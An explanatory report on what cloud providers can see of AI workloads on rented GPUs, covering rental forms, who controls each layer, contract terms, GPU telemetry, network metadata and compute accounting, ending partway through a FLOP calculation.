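# What cloud providers can see of AI workloads on rented GPUs

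## How GPU rental works and who controls each layer

A cloud provider is a company that owns computers in data centers and rents them out over the internet. The most important part of these computers for artificial intelligence (AI) is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. AI developers can rent GPUs by the hour and install whatever software they like. The provider knows who is paying and which machines are busy, but usually not which AI model a customer is running or what people do with it. How much more it could learn depends first on which parts of the rented machine it controls.

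The industry calls this kind of rental infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines IaaS as a service in which the customer obtains processing power, storage and network capacity and can run any software on them, including its own operating system. The customer does not control the underlying infrastructure, except perhaps for a few network settings such as a firewall. The paper also includes metering in its definition of a cloud. The provider measures how much storage, processing or bandwidth a customer uses, typically to charge for it, so some record of use exists whatever the customer runs.

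With a hosted model interface, by contrast, the company runs the model on its own servers, and the customer sends it prompts (the questions or instructions that a user types) and gets back the model's outputs. Mell and Grance call this software as a service, where the customer uses an application run by the provider and can change little more than some settings. The company chose the model, so it knows which one is running, and every prompt passes through its software. One firm may well sell both kinds of service, and it will know far more about the customers of its hosted models than about those who rent its machines. The line between the two is a little blurred. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how providers could help regulate AI, leaves out services that offer ready-made models but includes some in-between platforms on which customers can use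 the hardware flexibly enough.

### An example customer and some basic terms

A small software company that wants its own AI assistant might rent a server with eight GPUs, download an open-weight model, modify it and serve it to its users. Servers with eight GPUs are common. *CoreWeave*, a review of the GPU cloud of that name by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that practically all of the cloud's customers rent whole machines, which have eight GPUs in the standard design and four in NVIDIA's newer rack-sized systems.

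A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model has published these numbers, so anyone can copy them. Training means adjusting the weights using data, and inference means using fixed weights to produce outputs. The customer in the example first trains the downloaded model a little further on a small dataset of its own, which is called fine-tuning. After that, every answer to a user is inference. The original training took far more computing and happened on somebody else's machines.

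Each of these jobs is a workload, which Heim and colleagues define as a particular piece of software that will run on a particular set of hardware. Their definition doesn't require anyone to know the input data in advance. This is normal for inference, since the customer doesn't know when it starts its assistant in the morning what users will ask that day.

This report divides what a provider might see into content and metadata. Content is the code, weights, data, prompts and outputs. Metadata is everything that someone can record about a workload without reading its content, such as how long the rental lasted, how much electricity the server drew or how many bytes left it. Heim and colleagues note that certain kinds of metadata could still expose details of a customer's data.

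### The layers, from the building to the prompt

The lowest layer is the building, which supplies electricity, cooling and network connections to the servers inside. Each server has ordinary processors (CPUs), GPUs, memory, storage and network links. Software on the CPU schedules the GPUs' tasks. Each server also contains a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which reports temperature and power readings and lets technicians restart the machine or reinstall its software even when the main operating system has failed.

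Providers differ on who may access this controller. Nanos and colleagues describe it as a huge attack surface and report that some GPU clouds still give customers direct access to it. CoreWeave disables the connections between the controller and the customer's operating system. Its very large customers can reach the controllers of their own machines, but only through a guarded gateway.

The provider may run a hypervisor on top of the hardware, which is software that creates virtual machines (VMs). A VM behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system, although it may use only part of a physical one. Heim and colleagues say this layer lets the provider divide up its hardware and isolates provider and customer from each other.

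The next layer is the operating system, which starts programs and gives them memory and files, along with the GPU driver, the software that programs use to send work to the GPU and read its condition. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever has privileged control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's usage counters. A provider that relies on readings from software the customer controls is therefore trusting the customer not to tamper with them.

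The remaining layers are specific to AI. Model-serving software loads the weights from disk into the GPUs' memory, then accepts prompts and sends back outputs. The prompts come from the model's users, who may not know which company owns the server.

### Three forms of rental

A customer can rent the same eight GPUs as a virtual machine, a bare-metal server or a container on someone else's machine. The table shows who usually controls each layer. In the container column, "host" means the machine's owner.

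| Layer | VM with passthrough GPUs | Bare-metal server | Container on a marketplace host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, network | Provider | Provider | Host, or the data center it uses |
| Server and management controller | Provider | Provider; some customers get access to the controller | Host |
| Hypervisor | Provider | None needed | Usually none |
| Operating system | Provider runs the one underneath, customer the one inside the VM | Customer, or provider on managed services | Host |
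| GPU driver | Customer | Customer, or provider on managed services | Host |
| Serving software, weights, handling of prompts | Customer | Customer | Customer |

**Virtual machine with passthrough GPUs.** Passthrough means that the hypervisor gives the customer's VM direct access to a physical GPU. The server then runs a host operating system and, inside the VM, a guest operating system. According to Amazon Web Services' *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon manages everything from the host operating system and the virtualization layer down to the physical security of the building, and the customer manages the guest operating system and the applications on it.

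The GPU driver runs in the guest. Vultr, another cloud company, gives its customers instructions for removing the driver and installing a different version. The same instructions cover passthrough VMs and bare-metal servers because both provide direct access to a physical GPU. They do not apply to Vultr's virtual-GPU rentals, where the driver version is managed at the hypervisor on the host. Virtual GPUs let providers split a single GPU among several customers, so they don't suit a company that needs eight whole GPUs.

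Some providers run VMs even when a customer rents the whole server. Nanos and colleagues name Nebius and Crusoe, two GPU clouds that do not split up their servers but still use VMs because VMs make storage easier to manage and networks easier to separate. VMs are also quicker to start and stop than physical servers.

**Bare-metal server.** The provider can also rent out the physical machine itself. No hypervisor runs on it, and customers have direct access to the hardware, according to AWS's *Host and Instance Features*. Oracle's *First Principles* goes further, describing unfettered access to hardware and firmware, the low-level software built into the components. In the simplest version of this rental, the customer is responsible for all the software, but Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls its network.

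Without a hypervisor, the provider has to enforce the separation between customers elsewhere, and many do so on a separate processor that sits between the server and the network. CoreWeave uses an NVIDIA data processing unit (DPU), which it describes as a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer". The DPU has its own processor cores and an operating system that runs independently of the customer's, and it handles routing, firewalls and traffic filtering. AWS likewise moves network and storage functions onto dedicated hardware. Oracle told Computer Weekly that its rivals retain some virtualization in their bare-metal services, while its own servers are completely bare and leave the customer to set up the entire software environment. Bare metal therefore removes the provider's software from the processors that the customer rents, but the provider remains in the path between the server and the outside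 world.

A customer who rents a "bare metal" server does not always control its operating system, and has to check the provider's documentation to find out who does. On its managed service, CoreWeave maintains the operating system image and the GPU and network drivers, and the customer chooses from the published images and supported driver versions. CrowdStrike security software comes installed by default. The customer is responsible for the programs it schedules on the machine.

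**Container on a marketplace host.** A container packages a program with the libraries it needs. It keeps the program separate from others on the same machine, but they all share the core of one operating system. On a GPU marketplace, the machine's owner, called the host, typically installs that operating system and the marketplace's software, and customers bring only their containers. The host is also responsible for the GPU driver, because NVIDIA requires it on the underlying system before a container can use the GPU.

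The provider's role is split between the marketplace company, which keeps the customer's account and takes the payment, and the host, which operates the hardware. Hosts range from professional data centers to individuals with a few spare GPUs, although not every marketplace is open to new amateur hosts. Runpod's Community Cloud host program, which let individual suppliers rent out machines through Runpod, no longer accepts new hosts. Existing hosts can continue but must pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish a person's or company's identity.

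Customers may also share a machine. Runpod's *Keeping Data Secure* explains that a customer has exclusive use of its GPUs while its container runs, but that the machine, which typically has four to eight GPUs, can run other customers' containers at the same time. The software company in the example would avoid this by renting all eight GPUs in one machine. Somebody else would still administer the operating system, which makes this the weakest of the three positions for a customer who wants to keep its work private.

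### Who is responsible for security

Providers publish documents that divide responsibility for securing a rented machine between themselves and the customer. AWS calls its own share security "of" the cloud and the customer's share security "in" the cloud. AWS must fix flaws in the hypervisor. The customer must fix flaws in the guest operating system and the serving software, and configure the firewall that AWS supplies.

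Heim and colleagues found broadly the same division at other providers. The provider guards the premises, updates firmware, disposes safely of old hardware and keeps customers isolated from one another. The customer protects the data its workloads collect or generate and controls its employees' access. Heim and colleagues judge that if both do their part well, they will stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not a well-resourced, state-backed group. The weights that the company in the example downloaded are already public, but an intruder could steal its modified weights and its users' prompts.

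How responsibility is divided between provider and customer depends on the form of rental. CoreWeave maintains everything needed for a healthy node, its word for a single server, with working GPUs, drivers and network. The customer is responsible for what it runs there. When a GPU fails, CoreWeave takes the node out of service and repairs it, but the customer has to have saved its progress. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes clients solely responsible for their software and data. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for GPU clouds that use its designs, adds the end user as a third party alongside the operator and tenant. In the example, the provider is the operator, the software company is the tenant, and the people who type prompts into the assistant are the end users.

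To meet these duties, a provider has to monitor the health of its hardware, which it can do without reading any content. The documents assign responsibility for the work and for any failure to do it, but they are a poor guide to who can see what. AWS, for instance, has no duty to maintain a customer's guest operating system, yet it runs the layer directly beneath, and the division of duties doesn't show what access that gives it in practice.

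### Five questions about a customer

Providers already keep records for billing, maintenance, fraud detection and legal compliance. Heim and colleagues propose that providers also use such information to check who their large customers are, how much computing power they use and what type of workload they run. They also propose closer checks on code and data if privacy-preserving methods become available. A provider might want to know the following about the company with the eight-GPU server.

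1. **Who is the customer?** The account bears a name and a payment card. Another person or firm may stand behind them, possibly one to which the provider may not lawfully sell.
2. **How much computing does it use?** The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as one multiplication. Eight GPUs can perform only so many of these in a month, however the customer spends them.
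3. **What kind of work is it?** The server might be training a model or answering users. It might also be doing something unrelated to AI, since graphics and scientific simulation run on GPUs too.
4. **Which model is it?** The customer downloaded a model with a public name and then changed its weights, so a full answer would cover both the original and the changes.
5. **To what end?** An assistant that drafts replies to customers' complaints and one that drafts fraudulent emails can run on the same server, with the same weights and the same serving software. The difference lies in the prompts and in what people do with the outputs after these have left the machine.

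## Being able to look, being allowed to look, and looking

Whether a provider can answer these questions depends on what "can" means. It may refer to technical reach (whether anyone at the provider could read the customer's memory or disks with the equipment and software in place), permission (what the contract and the law allow), or practice (what the provider's staff and automated systems read from day to day). The provider in the example might be able to read every prompt the assistant receives, but have promised not to and never have tried.

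Writers on cloud computing often confuse being able to look with being allowed to look. *CloudFormer* (Shahbazinia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that providers have "no visibility into the applications running inside VMs due to privacy constraints". But privacy constraints limit what a provider may do without changing what its hypervisor can do. The paper's own method relies on watching VMs from the host. The researchers recorded 206 measurements every second on a test server, including each VM's unused memory, and trained a model to predict how much a VM's neighbors would slow it down. Its predictions were off by 7.8% on average. "No visibility" here means that the provider stays outside the VM as a matter of policy, although it could get into an ordinary VM.

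### What the provider can reach

*Creating the First Confidential GPUs* (2023), by the NVIDIA engineers Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues, says that the hypervisor has full access to system memory and GPU memory unless hardware protections are switched on. System memory is the server's main memory, which the CPUs use, while GPU memory is on the GPU itself. The hypervisor keeps this access even when passthrough puts the customer's driver in charge of the GPU. In the example, users' prompts arrive in system memory, and the weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the assistant is running. Encrypting the disk or the network connection doesn't protect data in memory, because the software has to decrypt the data before it can compute with it.

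Someone who copied all this memory would still have to find the prompts in an enormous mass of bytes and work out how the serving software had stored them. Searching for a known pattern is much easier. Dhanuskodi and colleagues also have a reason to stress the hypervisor's power, since they helped build the hardware that removes it. For system memory, though, there is good independent evidence of that power, because Google runs a commercial service that reads the memory of customers' VMs from the hypervisor. Google's description of that service doesn't mention GPU memory.

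**Systems without operator access.** A provider can build its machines so that its own staff have no way in. AWS contrasts its Nitro System, the hardware and software on which its modern VMs run, with typical commercial hypervisors, which give administrators full access. Nitro has no equivalent of "root", the account that can do anything on an ordinary server. Its hypervisor has no command line or remote login, according to AWS slides (2026). Overall control of the server sits on separate cards, which work independently of the main board that holds the CPUs and memory.

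AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read a VM's memory or reach customer data on encrypted disks. Engineers doing maintenance use a limited set of administrative commands. AWS logs and audits these commands, and none of them gives access to customer data. AWS makes the same claim about data that customers send to a GPU, and AWSInsider (2024) quotes a list of covered machines that includes the P4, P5, G5 and G6 GPU servers.

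AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the design. Redford and Kuan reviewed the architecture for the firm in early 2023, concentrating on specific claims AWS had made about the security of the administrative commands. Their report is useful outside support for those claims, but an architecture review can't show how every server is running years later.

Nitro is designed to shut out AWS employees but not the hypervisor, which AWS writes and updates and which still allocates every VM's memory. The customer must therefore trust AWS as a company never to install a version that reads memory. Confidential computing instead uses hardware to block the hypervisor itself. AWS lists only its server rental service, its key management service and a few others as having no operator access. For its other services, it limits staff to the systems their task requires, records what they do and requires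 more than one person to approve sensitive operations.

**Bare metal and the smaller clouds.** A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so the provider needs another way to access its memory. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, rent bare-metal clusters and generally limit the cloud operator to read-only access to their systems. The paper connects these demands with the poor security it found at many neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that specialize in GPUs. Read-only access still lets the provider see something of even these customers' systems.

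A provider with its own login can still get into a machine that a customer rents whole. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, the provider confirmed that one of its own keys gave it full administrator rights on every machine, so it could read the customer's files without a hypervisor. At another point in the testing, the customer on at least one server had a path to the network processor that was supposed to enforce the provider's rules. A provider that monitors bare-metal customers from that processor has to secure it first, or the customer could tamper with what it reports.

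SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026 and found large differences in how well providers separated customers from one another. Some relied on containers alone, while others also put each customer's containers inside a VM, which left a second barrier if a container had a flaw. At one provider, the monitoring dashboard that the testers received as customers used a credential that could read logs and measurements from every other customer, including banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

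The exposed measurements included how busy the GPUs were, the names of projects, and request counts from vLLM, a program for serving language models. Anyone with that credential could see which customers were running inference and how many requests they were handling, without reading any prompts. The tests mainly measured what one customer could learn about another, and the sample was limited to providers that had supplied a cluster for testing. But the provider had collected these measurements, so presumably its own staff could read them too. The providers have since fixed the flaws or confirmed in writing that they were rolling out fixes.

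### What the contracts allow

All customers have a contract with their provider, but few can inspect its equipment. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) compares the technical and contractual guarantees of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and finds them similar on both counts. All three offer encryption and confidential computing, and have policies that limit when they may access customer data. The exceptions to those limits deserve a closer look, particularly those for abuse and legal demands.

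Under its Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS may access or use a customer's content only as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It must tell the customer about such an order unless doing so would be unlawful. The privacy clause has no separate exception for investigating abuse, although AWS could perhaps argue that stopping abuse is part of maintaining its services. AWS may also suspend a customer immediately, on notice and without having to read any content, if it reasonably determines that the customer's activity poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability.

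AWS also commits in its Service Terms that its personnel have no access to customer content on Nitro servers and no technical means of getting it. Because this promise covers what is technically possible, a customer who discovered a way in could accuse AWS of breaking its contract even if nobody had used it. The Customer Agreement lets AWS hand over content under a binding government order, but if its claims about Nitro are correct, AWS has no existing means of taking the contents of a running VM's memory. Whether a US government agency could force a provider to build such a means is a constitutional question.

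Microsoft's data protection addendum is broadly similar. It allows Microsoft to process customer data to provide its services and for certain related business operations, and to disclose the data as the customer directs or the law requires. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyzes companies' terms, Google may process customer data only to deliver the service unless the customer agrees to more in writing, and it can suspend a customer who breaches its acceptable use policy and doesn't fix the problem within 24 hours.

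CoreWeave reserves much broader rights. Its standard *Terms of Service*, last modified in June 2022, allow it to "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" that it reasonably believes necessary for a list of purposes, including enforcing its own rules. The same terms limit its use of customer data to what its privacy policy allows. But the *Privacy Policy* excludes "Processed Customer Data", which elsewhere in CoreWeave's contracts means whatever the customer uploads, creates or stores on the service. The limit therefore depends on a policy that doesn't cover the weights or prompts of the company in the example.

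A customer with enough bargaining power can get better terms. Meta rents from CoreWeave under a negotiated *Master Services Agreement*, in which CoreWeave agrees not to access, use or share processed customer data except as necessary to provide the service or as the law requires. A separate clause covers access and disclosure of information to government bodies. Its list of grounds is shorter than the one in the standard terms.

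| Ground or condition | CoreWeave's standard terms | CoreWeave's contract with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Legal demands | Any applicable law, legal process or valid government request | Binding court order or subpoena |
| Enforcing CoreWeave's terms | Yes, including investigating possible violations | Not listed |
| Fraud, security and technical problems | Yes | Yes |
| Customer support | Yes | Yes, for authorized users |
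| Protecting CoreWeave's staff, other customers and the public | Yes | Not listed |
| Advance notice to the customer | Not promised in the clause | Yes, where the law permits |

Meta's contract still attaches CoreWeave's general *Acceptable Use Policy*. Under that policy, CoreWeave may investigate suspected violations and may intercept or block a customer's traffic if the customer is breaking the law or the policy, but it doesn't have to do either. The policy also bans cryptocurrency mining without CoreWeave's written permission, but the ban alone doesn't show that CoreWeave checks for mining.

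Contracts restrict providers' use of metadata less than their use of customer content. AWS may use measurements of processor use, data transfer and disk activity from CloudWatch, its monitoring service, to develop and improve its services. A CoreWeave clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Aggregate Statistics Clause in Contracts* lets the company monitor a customer's use of the service and compile statistics and metadata about it, as long as these include no processed customer data. CoreWeave owns the resulting statistics. A provider that wanted to know whether the eight-GPU server was training or answering users would therefore face much looser contractual limits if it used power and traffic readings than if it opened the customer's files.

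### What providers do in practice

Contracts and technical designs can't show how much providers know about their customers' work. *Workload Intelligence* (Huang, Parayil and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people at Microsoft, calls cloud workloads "essentially opaque" to the platform that runs them. According to the paper, the only information the platform typically has is the type of VM the customer ordered and perhaps a label, such as one showing that the platform may evict the VM when it needs the space.

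A survey of all 990 internal workloads at a major cloud provider got answers for 188. Those workloads ran on more than 400,000 VMs with 1.4 million processor cores, and included web search, office software and real-time communication. Measured by the cores they used, about a quarter could tolerate delays, roughly 60% could cope with losing at least some of their VMs for a while, and a similar share had at least some freedom to move to another region. The provider could have saved money with this information. Without it, the provider had to guess, or assume that a VM needed the highest reliability and could not be moved.

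The customers in this survey were teams at the provider itself. The platform lacked information about what their workloads needed because nobody had supplied it in a usable form, so the gap had little to do with a privacy promise to outsiders. Some of that information, such as how long a team was prepared to wait for a result, might not have been in the workloads' memory anyway, and the gap isn't evidence of whether a hypervisor could read that memory.

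Huang and colleagues propose that workloads declare such traits through a common interface and update them as their needs change. The platform would warn workloads of events such as an approaching eviction. The researchers estimate that customers would pay 48.8% less on average, which gives an honest customer a good reason to take part. But the traits concern things like reliability, location and tolerance for delay, so a customer could declare them all without naming its model or its purpose. A customer with something to hide could also lie.

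The survey covers only the 19% of workloads whose teams replied, and it counts processor cores, not GPUs. It is decent evidence that a large platform can run workloads for years without knowing much about them, but it does not show that a provider has no way to find out.

**Google's search for mining software.** Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection service looks inside some customers' VMs for cryptocurrency mining programs and other malicious software, which attackers often install after breaking in. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cites a Google report in which 86% of compromised cloud machines were used for mining. Customers pay for the stolen computing time, so they have their own reasons to want the search.

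Google Cloud built the service into its hypervisor. It scans a VM's memory when the customer creates the VM and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing the VM or installing anything inside it. The service examines the names of running programs, how much processor time each is using, the machine code they have executed and readings from the CPU's hardware counters. It also computes short fingerprints, called hashes, of pages of memory and compares them with those of known mining software. It uses other rules to detect patterns such as numerical constants that mining programs need. When something matches, the service reports it to the customer and, where possible, identifies the program responsible.

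Customers originally had to turn on Google's scanning. It is now on by default for customers of the Premium tier of Security Command Center, Google's security product, but they can turn it off. The contents of memory enter Google's analysis system, where automated programs process them. Google says it analyzes only what is necessary to detect threats. The service also makes short-lived copies of disks and checks them for malware at least once a day, but it can't do this for disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages.

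Google doesn't scan Confidential VMs. At launch, Peacock presented this as a commitment that Google would never process their memory. In its current documentation, Google instead says that the service can't scan the memory because it is encrypted. The difference matters because a company can withdraw a commitment much more easily than it can defeat encryption.

Google's scanning shows that reading customers' memory from outside the VM is practical as a routine commercial service, at least on ordinary VMs. Google's documentation lists searches for mining software, rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence) and other malware, but not for AI models. Google would need different fingerprints to look for anything else, and customers might well object if scanning they accepted for their own protection were used for another purpose.

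### Microsoft's inquiry into an Israeli military unit

In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. This limit was technical, since Microsoft doesn't run those servers. In August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's own machines, in its Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a new inquiry in response.

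Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced in September 2025 that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. The evidence included information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said the review relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft did not read the ministry's content, and Smith cited the company's privacy commitments to customers as the reason.

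Smith was describing what Microsoft was allowed to look at and what it looked at in practice. The announcement left open whether Microsoft could technically have read the recordings, which would have depended partly on how the customer had encrypted them. The case concerned stored files and Microsoft's AI services, not rented GPUs. But companies that rent out GPUs have similar business records, and Microsoft's records, together with journalists' account of what a government customer was doing, were enough for it to cut off part of that customer's service. A storage bill shows how much data a customer keeps and where, but not what the files contain. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing.

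## What the provider records without opening the workload

Microsoft was able to act on its own business records, and companies that rent out GPUs also keep many such records. To find out what these records contain, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of six large and small providers and held six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the data into five classes.

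| Class of data | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing-related technical information | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level information | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by changing the workload |
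| Node-level information | How busy the GPUs' cores and memory are | Some did | Partly, by changing the workload |
| Workload-level information | Code, data, training settings | No | Does not arise |

The records further down the table are harder and more expensive to disguise. A customer can open an account under a false name with someone else's card, but it can't use more GPUs than it pays for, because the provider allocates the machines. To disguise its power draw or traffic, the customer has to change what the machines do, for instance by choosing a less efficient algorithm or leaving chips underused, and it pays for the wasted hours.

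Heim and colleagues say that, "by design", providers typically cannot retain or inspect workload-level information. For an ordinary VM, this limit reflects providers' practices more than the technical capabilities of their hypervisors.

The node-level row has become the most outdated since 2024. Whether a provider records a customer's GPU utilization now depends largely on who installs the monitoring software, which depends on how the provider can access the GPU.

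### In-band and out-of-band readings

In-band readings come through software on the rented machine, which queries the GPU's driver. NVIDIA supplies two tools for this. One, nvidia-smi, reports basic figures such as power draw, memory in use and utilization (how busy the GPU is). The other, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), also reads counters on the chip that show the activity of the GPU's cores and memory and the traffic between the GPU and the CPU.

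An out-of-band reading comes through separate management hardware, such as the baseboard management controller. It doesn't depend on the customer's operating system, so the customer can't switch it off by removing a program.

The two routes differ a lot in speed and detail. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) compares the interfaces available in clusters that run large language models (LLMs). DCGM can read each GPU about every 100 milliseconds, while SMBPBI, NVIDIA's out-of-band interface to the same GPUs, takes five seconds or more. The management controller can report a whole server's power draw every one to five seconds, and a device called a row manager adds up the draw of a row of racks every two seconds.

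A reading every five seconds is enough to tell whether a server was busy or idle during a month's rental, but not to follow individual training steps. When the researchers fine-tuned models on a single server, at least 100 steps ran in five minutes, so some steps would fall entirely between readings. A reading for the whole server also combines the GPUs' power use with that of the other components. On the eight-GPU server they studied, the GPUs accounted for only about half of the power that the data center had set aside for it.

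Taking in-band readings with DCGM raised the server's power draw by only 5 to 10 watts, but in some configurations it slowed the workload significantly. The researchers therefore had to measure performance in separate runs with DCGM switched off. This slowdown gives a provider a practical reason not to take the most detailed readings all the time, even where it can.

### What passthrough takes away

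With passthrough, the provider loses the in-band route. Patel, Gong and colleagues explain in *Towards Improved Power Management in Cloud GPUs* that clouds typically dedicate whole GPUs to individual VMs because this gives nearly the speed of a physical machine. The hypervisor gives up all control of a GPU it assigns this way. Both nvidia-smi and DCGM need the driver, which is in the customer's VM, so the customer can still use these tools but the provider can't run them from the host.

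Although most of the researchers on the 2024 study worked for Microsoft Azure, they got detailed GPU readings by running their tests inside VMs, as any cloud user would, where the in-band tools still worked. For the production clusters, they relied on the row manager's totals.

The out-of-band route still works under passthrough, but Patel, Gong and colleagues found that GPUs had no standard out-of-band protocol and that the manufacturers' own interfaces lacked detailed measurements. The 2024 study also reports that out-of-band commands could fail without returning an error. Both papers are about managing power, but the same gaps apply to monitoring customers.

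According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, the company's power-management software now communicates with management controllers through Redfish, a standardized interface, and can collect power and performance readings from NVIDIA's own DGX servers, from the H100 generation to the newer GB300. These readings don't go through the customer's driver, so passthrough should not block them.

When several VMs share a GPU, the hypervisor keeps some control, but NVIDIA offered no way to measure each VM's power use at the time Patel, Gong and colleagues wrote. Monfared and colleagues go further and say that virtualization prevents anyone from attributing computing use to a customer. That seems too strong for whole-GPU rentals, because the billing records already show which customer is renting them.

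### Who installs the monitoring software

On an ordinary VM, the provider generally measures the host automatically and leaves GPU measurement to the customer, according to recent documentation. Azure records processor, network and memory use from the moment the customer creates a VM, according to Broadcom's *Azure VM Metrics Collection*. These standard measurements don't include GPU utilization or GPU memory. A reply on Microsoft's support forum, *How to get the GPU metrics for virtual machine* (2026), tells customers to collect GPU metrics with NVIDIA's tools inside the VM.

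Other providers do much the same. Google Cloud's *Monitor GPUs* describes how customers install a monitoring program, or agent, on each VM to track every GPU and every process that uses one. Crusoe's *Virtual Machines Metrics* also begins with installing an agent. An older Nebius page, *Monitoring GPUs on Compute Cloud virtual machines*, describes an optional agent that sends readings to the company's own monitoring system, where they also help the support team investigate faults. Customers who install an agent to get a dashboard may therefore give the provider readings that it couldn't otherwise see because of passthrough.

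By contrast, a provider that manages the cluster often collects GPU measurements itself. Many AI customers rent their machines through managed Kubernetes, a service in which the provider runs the software that distributes containers across servers. CoreWeave's version has DCGM installed on all servers, and the company collects and stores the readings, according to *Hardware observability*. Crusoe collects GPU, processor, memory, disk and network measurements every 60 seconds and keeps them for 30 days, according to *CMK Telemetry*. Microsoft offers automatic GPU measurements for its managed Kubernetes as a preview feature, described in *Monitor GPU metrics*.

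CoreWeave's *Node details* dashboard shows each GPU's power draw, clock speed, memory use and temperature, and the state of the fast links between GPUs and between servers. On clusters that use Slurm, a program that assigns jobs to machines, it also shows which jobs are running and how long they have held their servers. The dashboard is meant for customers, but CoreWeave also collects and analyzes both in-band and out-of-band readings while workloads are active, and monitors logs for signs of trouble.

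Bare metal is like an ordinary VM in this respect. Heim and colleagues judged GPU utilization and hardware counters difficult to collect on bare-metal services because the customer installs the operating system. NVIDIA designed its NCX Infra Controller, which manages bare-metal clouds with many customers, on the principles that the rented machine is untrustworthy and that the provider sets no requirements for its operating system. A provider that follows these principles can't count on having an agent inside the machine.

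The table shows what a provider can record in each form of rental without reading content. A managed cluster may run on VMs or on bare metal, but it has its own column because the provider controls the monitoring software.

| Signal | VM with passthrough GPUs | Bare metal with the customer's own system | Managed cluster | Container on a marketplace host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines rented and hours of use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Marketplace and host |
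| Traffic in and out of the server | Yes | Yes, from the network | Yes | Host, or the data center it uses |
| CPU and system memory use | Yes, from the hypervisor | Only with an agent | Yes | Host |
| Power draw of the whole server | Yes, out-of-band | Yes, out-of-band | Yes | Host, if the machine has suitable hardware |
| Power draw of each GPU | Out-of-band, more slowly | Out-of-band, more slowly | Yes, in-band | Host, in-band |
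| GPU utilization, GPU memory use and hardware counters | With an agent; partly out-of-band on newer servers | With an agent; partly out-of-band on newer servers | Yes, in-band | Host, in-band |

The small software company with eight GPUs could therefore reveal much more about the same assistant on a managed cluster than on an ordinary VM without an agent. The provider would have the hours, the traffic and a rough power reading from the VM, but might have a minute-by-minute record of each GPU in the cluster.

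### What network traffic shows

In every form of rental, the provider or the host's data center is on the path between the server and the internet. Encryption hides the content of the customer's traffic, but not the address at each end, the number of bytes going each way or when they pass. The network needs the addresses to deliver the data, and anyone on the path can count and time the bytes. The name of the website at the other end is often unencrypted too when the connection opens.

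Heim and colleagues note that providers already meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. Billing requires only a total, but a provider that wants to know where the data came from, and when, has to keep a more detailed log of connections.

Suppose the software company downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the files total about 140 gigabytes. A connection log might show about that much data arriving from Hugging Face's servers shortly after the rental began. The connection is encrypted, so the provider can't read the weights, but it could reasonably guess that the customer had downloaded a large model, and it would know roughly how large.

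A provider that sees 140 gigabytes arrive from Hugging Face might guess that the customer downloaded a model, but the guess could easily be wrong. Hugging Face also hosts datasets, which can be just as big. Websites often deliver large files through other companies' servers, and unrelated sites use the same server addresses, so an address may not identify the source. The customer could also download the model elsewhere first and copy it over, or route the traffic through a machine at another company. The provider would then still see that 140 gigabytes had arrived, but not that they came from a model repository.

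Traffic inside the cluster is harder to hide, because servers training one model together exchange data constantly over links that the provider usually built and maintains. Heim and colleagues point out that the source, destination and timing of this traffic can show which servers are working together. Even without traffic records, the provider can tell from the network's layout which servers can communicate. The volume and timing of traffic also give clues to the kind of job, as does the number of outside addresses involved, since a public assistant exchanges data with many more of them than a training run does.

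### Counting the computation

Compute accounting means estimating how many arithmetic operations a customer could have performed or did perform. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical budget, which a provider can calculate from billing records, from an empirical one, which uses measurements of the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the calculation that a cloud provider would make for each customer:

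FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of GPUs

Utilization here means the share of the chip's peak speed that the customer's software achieves. A provider that can't measure it can assume a typical value or estimate it from power draw.

Take a customer who rents 1,024 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 100% utilization the result is:

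1,024 × 2,592,000 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

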